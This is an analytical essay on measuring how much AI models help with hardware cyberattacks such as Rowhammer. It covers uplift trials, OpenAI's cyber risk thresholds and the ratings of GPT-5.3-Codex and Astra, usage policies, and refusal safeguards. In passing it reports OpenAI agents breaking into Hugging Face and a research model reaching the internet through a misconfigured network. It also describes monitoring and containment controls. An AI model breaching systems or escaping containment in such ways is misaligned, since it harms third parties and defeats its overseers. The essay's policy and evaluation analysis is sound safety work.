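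More runs help only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on each of ten memory modules. Runs on the same module tend to succeed or fail together, and statisticians measure this with a correlation *ρ* between 0 and 1. For *n* runs in groups of *m*, the equivalent number of independent runs is roughly:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.5, the hundred runs give about as much information as 18 independent runs. If the result depends entirely on the module, *ρ* is 1 and they give only as much as ten. In that case, the tester should buy more modules rather than repeat the test on the same ones.

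This also affects how an attacker would use a mediocre model. If each try has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But if the attack always works on one machine in five and never on the other four, ten tries on one machine still have only a 20 per cent chance of success.

An attacker also has to be able to fail without serious consequences and recognise each failure. An attacker who works on a copy of the target's software can fail a thousand times unnoticed. Failed Rowhammer attempts on someone else's machine may crash it and reveal little about what went wrong. The tester should therefore record how often the agent failed and what consequences each failure would have had for an attacker.

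### Compare people with and without the model

An agent's score doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out what a person could have done with existing tools. The score also comes from a test that skilled staff set up, often using a model that doesn't refuse requests.

The score can also be too low, because a person working with the agent might steer it away from a dead end. AISI noted that human help could have improved the Zero Energy results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The more an agent can do from a one-line request, the closer its score is to the chance that anyone able to set it up would succeed. To measure how much the agent adds, the tester still has to subtract that person's chance of succeeding without it.

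Measuring agents against the time experts need doesn't solve this. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and estimated the rest. From these times it can say, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This is useful for following progress, but it is based on how hard the tasks are for experts and doesn't measure how much a novice gains from a model. Also, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

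No controlled trial appears to have tested whether novices carry out cyberattacks better with a model than without one. The closest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), is about novices learning to take part in security competitions rather than to attack real systems.

Biology has better examples. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials of whether models help people with tasks related to biological and chemical weapons. Some of the trials were very small.

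| Participants | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 groups | Web search with or without a model, assigned at random | No significant uplift |
| 30 experts | Controlled trial with three arms | No significant uplift |
| 8 people | Controlled laboratory trial | No evidence of uplift |
| 57 novices | Tasks on a computer | Novices 4.16 times as accurate with a model |
| 153 novices | Randomised trial in a real laboratory, with the analysis planned in advance | No significant uplift on the main measure, but a modest benefit on intermediate steps |

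The trial with eight people could hardly have detected an effect. If four of them had a model and four didn't, and each either succeeded or failed, even three successes with the model and none without it wouldn't have been statistically significant.

The two largest trials suggest that a model can help a lot with computer tasks and much less with work at a laboratory bench. The comparison is loose because the trials used different tasks and models, with the laboratory trial using models from mid-2025. Writing exploit code is closer to the computer tasks, but getting it to work on a particular piece of memory may be more like laboratory work. A trial of hardware attacks that stopped once participants had written the code could therefore exaggerate uplift.

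The size of the trial depends on who takes part. In the invented example used earlier to explain uplift, a model raised a novice's chance of a complete attack from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent, and a person with hardware skills went from 3.2 to 25.6 per cent. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances without and with the model, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference needs roughly this many people in each group:

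7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

That gives about 1,400 people per group in a trial of novices, compared with about 35 in a trial of people with hardware skills. No company is likely to recruit that many novices, but a novice trial becomes practical if it measures an earlier stage. In the same example, the chance that a novice understands the research and writes suitable code rises from 5 to 40 per cent, and about 20 people per group would be enough to detect that increase. The company would then have to report the result as help with the code, not with the whole attack.

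### A test for hardware attacks

The tester should own every machine in the test. On a rented server, a Rowhammer attack could corrupt another customer's data, and the server's owner might change its defences during the test. The machines need to be on a network with no route to the internet, and someone who can cut the power needs to monitor them. After each run, the tester should restore the firmware as well as the disk, because a firmware change can survive an ordinary reset.

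The processors and memory should come from several makers, and the agent or participant shouldn't know in advance which defences they have. A specialist should already have attacked some of the machines successfully. A few machines should be too new for published research to cover, since experts have needed so much time to adapt to unfamiliar hardware. The cache-timing, Spectre, Rowhammer and firmware tasks need separate scores, because a good result on the quick processor tasks could otherwise hide a complete failure on memory.

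Novices and specialists would each work with and without the model, and the tester would also run the model alone as an agent.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Novices with the model and novices without it | Whether people with no background get further |
| Specialists with the model and specialists without it | How much time it saves, and whether it gets them past obstacles that stop them now |
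| The agent alone and specialists without it | How much of the work no longer needs a person |

The tester should randomly assign novices to work with or without the model. Everyone should have the same papers, public tools, machines and time, so that only the model differs. There may not be enough Rowhammer specialists for two groups of 35, so each specialist could do two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order. This design needs fewer people, but what they learn on the first task may help them with the second.

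Before the trial starts, the tester should write down the main measure and how long each person has. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to search the results for whichever stage shows the largest or smallest effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) takes a small step in this direction by separately listing the tests that inform its judgement on the most serious cyber level.

Participants who succeed will know how to attack a real machine, so the tester should vet everyone and keep all functioning exploits inside the laboratory. Novices can use older machines whose weaknesses are already public. Only the specialists and the isolated agent need to work on current machines.

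A large AI company can afford this test. If a Rowhammer run takes three hours, 72 runs take nine days on one machine or less than a day on ten. Recruiting people and building a reliable way to restore the machines would probably cost more than running the model.

Irregular warns that results from different dates aren't comparable, even on the same version of FrontierCyber, because vulnerabilities become public and the challenges get easier. The memory in a hardware test would stay vulnerable for longer because no update can repair it, but public attack tools would keep improving. So each time the company tested a new model, it would also have to test a new group of people working without it.

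## Turn test results into a risk level and a release decision

After a good exploit test shows what a model can do, a company still has to decide whether to release it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published rules for making that decision. These rules rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company says it will add safeguards or restrict release. The companies borrow from each other. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards resemble Anthropic's. In 2026 OpenAI applied its rules to two difficult cyber cases, which show how a threshold works in practice.

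### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability. The higher one refers to zero-day exploits, which use flaws that a system's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
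| Critical | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

OpenAI designed both levels around severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

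The biological threshold in the same document is much closer to a measure of uplift than the cyber threshold is. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The cyber threshold doesn't specify a type of attacker or a baseline year. A trial that compares people with and without a model would therefore provide direct evidence for the biological rating but only indirect evidence for the cyber one.

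In December 2025, OpenAI also said more plainly that a model counts as High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This test differs slightly from the one in the framework. A Rowhammer exploit that needs an account on the machine isn't a remote exploit, but it might still count as a useful vulnerability under the framework's wording.

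In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It divides cyber ability into three tiers. Tier 1 covers models that offer no more than public resources do, or that give material technical help to attacks using known methods. The top two tiers closely follow High and Critical, although Tier 2 specifies that the model helps "small organizations". The document uses a much lower threshold for harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks.

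Neither set of cyber levels mentions Rowhammer, Spectre or any other hardware attack. Words such as "vulnerabilities" and "systems" are broad enough to include these attacks, but OpenAI's explanation of the Critical risk refers to exploits "for all software". A hardware-level exploit would count only if someone at the company decided that the general wording covered it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, the precautionary High

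On one set of security competition tasks, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began to plan as though each new model might reach the High risk level.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company first reached that rating in February. OpenAI looked at past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required the same three skills. It paired each skill with a test and set a warning score.

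| Skill | Test | Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Main gap in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced vulnerabilities | Professional security competitions | About the same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Isolated puzzles with planned solutions |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Nothing about operating systems or kernels |
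| Carrying out a whole attack | OpenAI's own simulated networks | Above the warning score, with some scenarios unsolved | No defenders who could interrupt the attack |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three warning scores. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough, yet the two models differed by only three points on CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI associates with consistency. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so a three-point gap is about three runs out of 102 and could easily be luck. The simulated networks may have shown a bigger improvement, but it would be hard to conclude from CVE-Bench alone that only GPT-5.3-Codex was consistent enough.

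GPT-5.3-Codex was a close case. OpenAI considered high scores on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, so the results didn't prove that the model was High. The company applied the High safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule the rating out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, writing that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's announcement that day mentioned no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

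Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, an outside test, supports the more cautious reading. It found that GPT-5.3-Codex was good at well-defined tasks but weak at long-term planning, and completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular thought the model would noticeably help moderately skilled operators and help experts with narrow parts of their work. It called the High rating a conservative way to deploy the model.

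For hardware risk, the tests' coverage matters more than the close call. A model could be excellent at adapting Spectre to a new processor without scoring any higher on CVE-Bench. It would reach the warning scores only if it was also good at attacking web applications and networks.

### Astra, the first Critical model

Six months later OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about the next level up, Critical. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

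Since memory of old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench score, the newer set of 20 was better evidence for that decision.

The expert-led tests most closely matched the wording of the threshold. Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain root access from an ordinary account. The second result is relevant to the last step of a Rowhammer attack, although Astra started from software flaws.

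This evidence clearly shows that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for well-defended software. It's less clear evidence that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, since the examples in OpenAI's announcement involve browser software and one operating system. OpenAI had some reason to generalise, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use. None of the examples involves a hardware fault.

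OpenAI took these measurements with the access it planned to give approved security professionals, not under the default product's restrictions. That is appropriate for a rating, which concerns the model's full ability, but the release decision also depends on the safeguards.

### What the Critical rating changed

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should have stopped developing a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped part of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls.

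| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Couldn't rule out Critical, and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
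| 3 September | Released Astra |

The pause had two causes: the early evidence about Astra, and the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls, which include stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

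Whether this followed the framework depends on how strictly one reads it. In February, OpenAI treated a possible High as a High. If a possible Critical likewise counts as a Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had specified the new safeguards. But OpenAI could reply that it was specifying them at the time, and that it held back any work that didn't comply. An outsider can't easily settle this, because the 2025 framework set no Critical standard to compare the new controls with, and OpenAI wrote its requirements while it had a Critical model to release.

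OpenAI released Astra with its strongest cyber functions switched off for most users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could do defensive work such as secure code review, but not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and approved defenders were to get them later. The article also reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. In the spring, Mythos Preview exploited the assigned vulnerability in 17 per cent of those tasks, though the two models may have been tested under different conditions.

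OpenAI warned that the safeguards could mistake ordinary users' legitimate activity for misuse, including long tasks unrelated to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

### Restrict the model or restrict its functions

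In April, Anthropic handled a similar problem differently by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It later sold one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is closer to what OpenAI did with Astra.

A limited release still protects the public if the model's refusals and filters turn out to be weak, because most attackers can't reach the model, but it also keeps the model from most defenders. Selling one model with different safeguards for different users helps far more people, but a way around the stricter safeguards could give anyone with an account the model's full abilities. The better choice depends on how reliable the safeguards are and how much the unrestricted model would help an attacker.

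Hardware attacks complicate the choice because the specialists who may gain most from a model are the sort of people a trusted programme would admit. Admitting them is mostly good for defence, but the company then has to consider leaked exploits and stolen accounts, even if nobody in the programme intends harm.

### A model that can port Rowhammer

Suppose a company tests an agent that can't discover a new kind of hardware attack but can adapt a published Rowhammer attack to memory that the attack's inventors never tried. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a test machine and gains root access.

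Attacking one kind of weakness with a published method doesn't meet the Critical threshold, which requires either zero-day exploits in many systems or novel strategies for whole attacks.

A High rating is harder to rule out. The agent doesn't automate a whole operation, because someone else has to get the account and decide what to do with root access. But it does automate the exploitation of a vulnerability, and arguably part of the discovery. Rowhammer was already known when the Phoenix team found previously unknown gaps in the defences of a particular set of DDR5 modules. An agent that finds similar gaps in another maker's chips has also discovered something new, even if it uses a known method.

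The vulnerability also has to be "operationally relevant", meaning useful in real attacks. Rowhammer has no documented criminal use after twelve years, so it probably wouldn't qualify today. But a model that made Rowhammer exploits much easier to port could make them useful to attackers, and a company that relied on the lack of past attacks would then underestimate the model's risk.

The same skill could justify different ratings depending on how much of the work the agent does and how widely it succeeds. These ratings are an interpretation of OpenAI's wording, not decisions the company has made.

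| What the tests show | Likely rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps a specialist port the attack faster | Tier 1, below High | It gives technical help with a known method |
| The agent ports the attack to one new type of module by itself | Probably Tier 1, with a case for High | It automates exploitation, but on few targets |
| The agent ports the attack to most modules it meets, including those in cloud servers | High | It removes the step that stops people from using the attack widely |
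| The agent also gets the first foothold and steals data without help | High | It automates a whole operation against defended targets |

If the company did what OpenAI did in February, it would treat the second case as High unless it could rule that rating out. Ruling it out would require results from many modules and several makers.

A general-purpose agent that could do all this would probably also be good at software exploits, and would already be rated High for that reason. The hardware result would then leave the rating unchanged, but it would show that the company's safeguards had to cover Rowhammer code as well as ordinary malware. A company that looked only at the overall rating could easily miss this.

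The rating matters more for an open-weight model because a company can't withdraw parameters that people have already downloaded. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that cyber misuse is a relatively low-stakes risk when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. Withdrawing the model doesn't remove exploits that people have already saved, though. For the agent in this example, a hosted release with safeguards that cover Rowhammer code seems defensible, but an open-weight release would need much better evidence that the agent adds little to the public tools.

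### Criticisms of self-assessment

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose most of the tests and decided whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. Its leadership can also reject its safety group's advice. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), Constantin covers a Financial Times report that in July, just before the Astra decision, the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

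Critics gained a better argument on September 20, less than three weeks after the Astra rating, when a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company had tightened network isolation weeks earlier but missed a route out. It has since built a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The incident involved safeguards for containing a model rather than stopping a malicious user, but OpenAI judged both kinds.

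*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the wording, calling the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It objects to the emphasis on automation because a model could make human attackers far more capable well before it automated their work. This objection applies particularly well to hardware attacks, where a model that cut a specialist's porting time from months to days would be a serious development but might not reach High under a strict reading.

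OpenAI rates a model by judging all the evidence, and assumes the model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. This precaution makes vague wording less dangerous, but only for abilities that somebody tests, so it doesn't help with hardware exploits if nobody runs a hardware test.

On 18 August, while Astra's rating was still undecided, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had to revise parts of the framework, because the old version told it to halt at Critical without describing safeguards that would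 let it resume. But the framework constrains OpenAI less if the company can rewrite it while deciding how to rate a model.

Money could influence any of these decisions. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit also alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In its defense, OpenAI can point to training runs that it stopped at its own expense. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports the company's view that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground to others. The argument is reasonable, but it implies that a company acting alone has a reason to keep its pauses short.

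### Outside assessors and legal duties

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will get access to some of the material that OpenAI's researchers have, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. The company says the organisations' assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that requires independent assessment of OpenAI's safety controls.

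In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the deal falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when these restrictions have affected its conclusions.

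The bigger limitation for hardware exploits is that none of the four organisations has the job of finding out how much a model would help someone attack a computer. The first assessments cover whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't.

Legal duties cover cyber risk more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places the heaviest duties on developers that earn over $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Before it deploys a model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment.

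In the European Union, OpenAI follows the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes cyber offence among the risks the company assesses and commits it to a safety report for each covered model. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It also has to determine whether a serious incident is reportable and, if so, notify the authorities by the legal deadline.

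These duties make a decision easier to inspect, but OpenAI still defines the cyber tiers and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. Under its framework, it "may" seek advice from outside experts and use independent evaluators, but it doesn't have to. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to test a model on Rowhammer or Spectre, so it could publish a complete cyber assessment without finding out whether the model can write either attack.

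## Decide which requests a model should refuse

Refusing every request about Rowhammer would be a mistake, because the people who defend against it have to carry out the attack themselves. Memory makers keep their defences secret, and modules of the same type can behave differently, so a cloud operator that wants to know whether its servers are vulnerable has to attack them. Most of what the public knows about weak spots in DDR4 and DDR5 comes from researchers who wrote attack code.

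Security specialists call knowledge like this dual-use. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, applies the term to cyber capabilities in general, because the techniques used in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and vulnerability research can also cause harm.

A Rowhammer test program and a Rowhammer attack can be identical up to the first bit flip. The test then reports the flip, while the attack uses it to corrupt something valuable. On modern memory, causing the flip is often the harder step. The ZenHammer team could reuse published methods for turning flips into access, but needed new research to get flips from unfamiliar machines. A model that helped anyone "test" a new DDR5 module, and refused only to write code that exploits the flips, could therefore give an attacker the part they were missing and withhold a part that researchers had already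 published.

### What separates one request from another

Six features help separate harmless requests from dangerous ones: how much detail the user wants, whether the output would work, whether there is a named target, whether there is proof of permission, how much damage a successful attack could do, and how much of the answer is already public. Requests often look harmless on some of these features and dangerous on others.

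The amount of detail in an answer is easy to see, but it can be a misleading measure of how much the answer would help an attacker. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, gives "detailed instructions for building a bomb" as an example of what a model should never provide. Detail is a reasonable test for bombs, but a history of Rowhammer can run to fifty detailed pages without helping anyone attack anything. Whether the code works is a better test, but a chat model can't apply it because it has no access to the memory. In the uGen tests, even an agent that could take measurements on a processor misjudged its own failures. If a company trains its model to refuse only working exploits, the model will probably provide many that almost work, which skilled users can finish.

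A request to attack a particular company's server strongly suggests malicious intent. If a request names no target, that is weaker evidence of harmless intent for hardware exploits than for other exploits, because an attacker can buy the same type of memory as the target's and practise on it. A request that gives only a part number could come from someone testing their own module or from someone preparing to attack another machine.

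The model usually has only the user's word that they have permission. A thief can type the same request as a researcher. The company can check a user's identity and employer outside the conversation, but it still can't see where the code goes afterwards.

The possible damage is greater when the target is hard to repair, as memory is. An answer carries less risk only where it repeats public material. Helping someone run Google's old test program adds little risk, but helping them adapt an attack to memory that no paper covers could add a lot.

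A rough formula shows how some of these factors combine. Let *f* be the share of people making a request who mean harm, *u* the uplift they would get, *H* the damage from one successful attack, and *C* the cost of a refusal to an honest user. Refusing is worthwhile when:

*f* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *f*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one requester in a thousand means harm, a successful attack does $1 million of damage, and a refusal costs an honest user $100 of extra work. In the earlier invented example, a model that helped only with code raised a novice's chance of success by 0.7 percentage points. The expected damage is $7 per request, less than the $100 cost of a refusal, so the model should answer. A model that helped with the last three stages raised the chance by 25.5 points. The expected damage is then $255, so the model should refuse. If identity checks cut the malicious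 share to one in ten thousand, the expected damage falls to $25.50 and the model should answer.

So the right answer depends on the model and the user as well as the wording of the request. The example may overstate how much identity checks help, though, because the attackers who pass them could be more skilled than the rest and gain more from the model.

### The written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with their models. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which covers how a model should behave. A usage policy alone doesn't determine what a model will answer, since a model can comply with a request that breaks the policy or refuse one that the policy allows.

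OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the company's terms.

| Subject | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on other people's systems | Bans "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" | Bans using Claude to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" without the owner's authorisation |
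| Privilege escalation | No separate rule | Bans using Claude to "escalate unauthorized privileges" |
| Firmware and hardware | No separate rule | Bans hidden tools for unauthorised remote access, "including firmware modifications or hardware implants" |
| Security research | No separate rule | Permits it on the user's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or within an authorised bug bounty |
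| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Adjusted safeguards for verified users; separate terms for some government customers |

Neither policy mentions Rowhammer or Spectre. Anthropic's clause on firmware and hardware concerns tools that maintain access to a machine, so a Rowhammer exploit that gains root once and leaves nothing behind falls under the more general clauses on exploiting vulnerabilities and escalating privileges.

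Anthropic's rules are more specific because the company added a section on computer and network attacks in August 2025. *Usage policy update* explains that the growing ability of Anthropic's models to act as agents had created a risk of malware and large-scale abuse. The company said it still supported searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

OpenAI's ban has no written exception for consent, so read literally it covers a penetration tester who breaks into a client's system at the client's request, even though OpenAI runs an access programme for such testers. The ban gives "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example, so it is probably aimed at abuse. The policy also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't specify whether that means tests of OpenAI's own models or of anyone's systems.

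OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model should follow a user's instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is an answer that gives as much help as possible while leaving out the dangerous part.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two rules from the February 2025 Spec that could apply to exploits. One prohibits facilitating illicit behaviour, and the other restricts "informational hazards", or facts that are dangerous to spread. The second rule lets a model transform restricted content that the user supplies, for example by translating it. This exception arguably covers a user who pastes in a published attack for one processor and asks for a version that runs on another, even though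 the adaptation may be the part they couldn't do themselves. A model could still refuse under the rule on illicit behaviour if the user's illicit purpose was clear.

### Why does Rowhammer flip bits?

Both companies' rules allow a model to give this explanation. It doesn't breach anyone's system, and the cyber clauses in Anthropic's policy concern attacks and the tools for them. Even if the explanation counts as an information hazard, the risk is small, because the physics has been public since 2014 and gives an attacker almost no help.

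The answer is less clear if the user adds that they want to attack a neighbour's server. OpenAI's rule on illicit behaviour might then apply, and Anthropic prohibits requests with a stated malicious intent even from verified users. The published rules don't settle whether the model should withhold a textbook explanation from this user, or give it and refuse whatever they ask for next. Withholding it would achieve little, since the user could look it up, but the threat is a good reason to refuse any code.

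### Can you help me check my own memory?

A model has strong reasons to help this user. OpenAI's ban covers only "another's" system, and Anthropic permits "security research, testing, or tool development conducted on systems you own or operate". Helping someone run a public test tool and understand the results carries very little risk. The model should also warn them that a clean result doesn't prove the memory is safe, since some of the modules that resisted the ZenHammer team's first attempt produced bit flips after more research.

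If the public tools find nothing, the user might ask an agent to develop a new attack for that module. Anthropic's exception would still apply because the user owns the machine. But the attack may also work on other people's memory of the same type, and owning a module is not evidence of how someone will use the attack. The policy would prohibit using it on somebody else's computer, but by then the user would have the code.

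The phrase "own or operate" is also ambiguous when a customer rents a virtual machine. The customer operates the machine but doesn't own the physical memory underneath, which belongs to the cloud provider, and a Rowhammer test there could corrupt another customer's data. The sensible reading is therefore that the customer needs the provider's permission.

### Write code to gain root on a machine I don't own

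A model should refuse this request by default. If the owner hasn't given permission, it clearly falls under Anthropic's clauses on exploiting vulnerabilities and escalating privileges. It also falls under OpenAI's ban on breaching someone else's system, at least once the user runs the code.

But people often have permission to attack machines they don't own. A bank may hire a firm to attack its servers, and companies that run bug bounties invite strangers to try. Anthropic's policy permits both within the agreed limits. OpenAI's text doesn't specify whether either is allowed, although Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved organisations had mostly used its cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test.

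A user who claims permission in a chat has given the model no evidence of it. The model could offer to explain how to defend against privilege escalation or how to arrange an authorised test, and the company could direct the user to its verification programme. A Rowhammer test on rented servers would need permission from the cloud provider as well as the bank.

### How companies carry out the rules

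Companies use several layers of safeguards because each one misses things. In December 2025, OpenAI said it couldn't rely on "any single category of safeguards" (Security Boulevard, *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk*, 2025).

The company first trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that GPT-5.3-Codex had learned to refuse. Requests for help with hardware attacks are often less obviously malicious. Much of a Rowhammer program, for example, consists of memory reads and timing measurements, which also appear in programs that test a computer's speed.

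A misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers for prohibited content, can catch some of what the first layer misses. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes two groups of activity that Anthropic's safeguards were blocking in July 2026. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have almost no legitimate purpose, and users couldn't unblock them through an ordinary application. Verified users could apply for access to high-risk dual uses, which include exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive tools.

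A request for a Rowhammer exploit would probably fall into the dual-use group, whoever owned the machine. A researcher can therefore follow the usage policy and still be blocked. Anthropic states in its policy that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken a rule.

Account review covers a user's behaviour over time, which matters when each request looks innocent by itself. A series of questions about memory layout, then timing, then page tables might come from a student or from someone building an attack. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, slow down or limit their access, or close the account. OpenAI bans accounts and sometimes shares what it learns with other organisations. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo (2025) counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024, though these also included scams and influence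 campaigns. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

Review often comes too late to stop the first harmful answer. Once somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company's classifiers and account checks don't apply, and the model's training is the company's only remaining safeguard.

The last layer is verified access, which means fewer refusals for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

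### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Security researchers and teams who needed a more capable or more permissive model for defensive work could apply to join an invitation-only programme. They still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies.

In June, OpenAI added the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell, so their customers can benefit without joining the programme. That suits a small cloud company with no hardware security staff, but it means OpenAI depends on the security companies to control how people use the model.

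Daybreak Red is the tier that matters most for exploits. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), it is the only tier that gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.6 Sol to find zero-day vulnerabilities, combine them into exploits and refuse fewer requests for such work. The model completed 95 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's own test of higher-risk tasks, which include privilege escalation.

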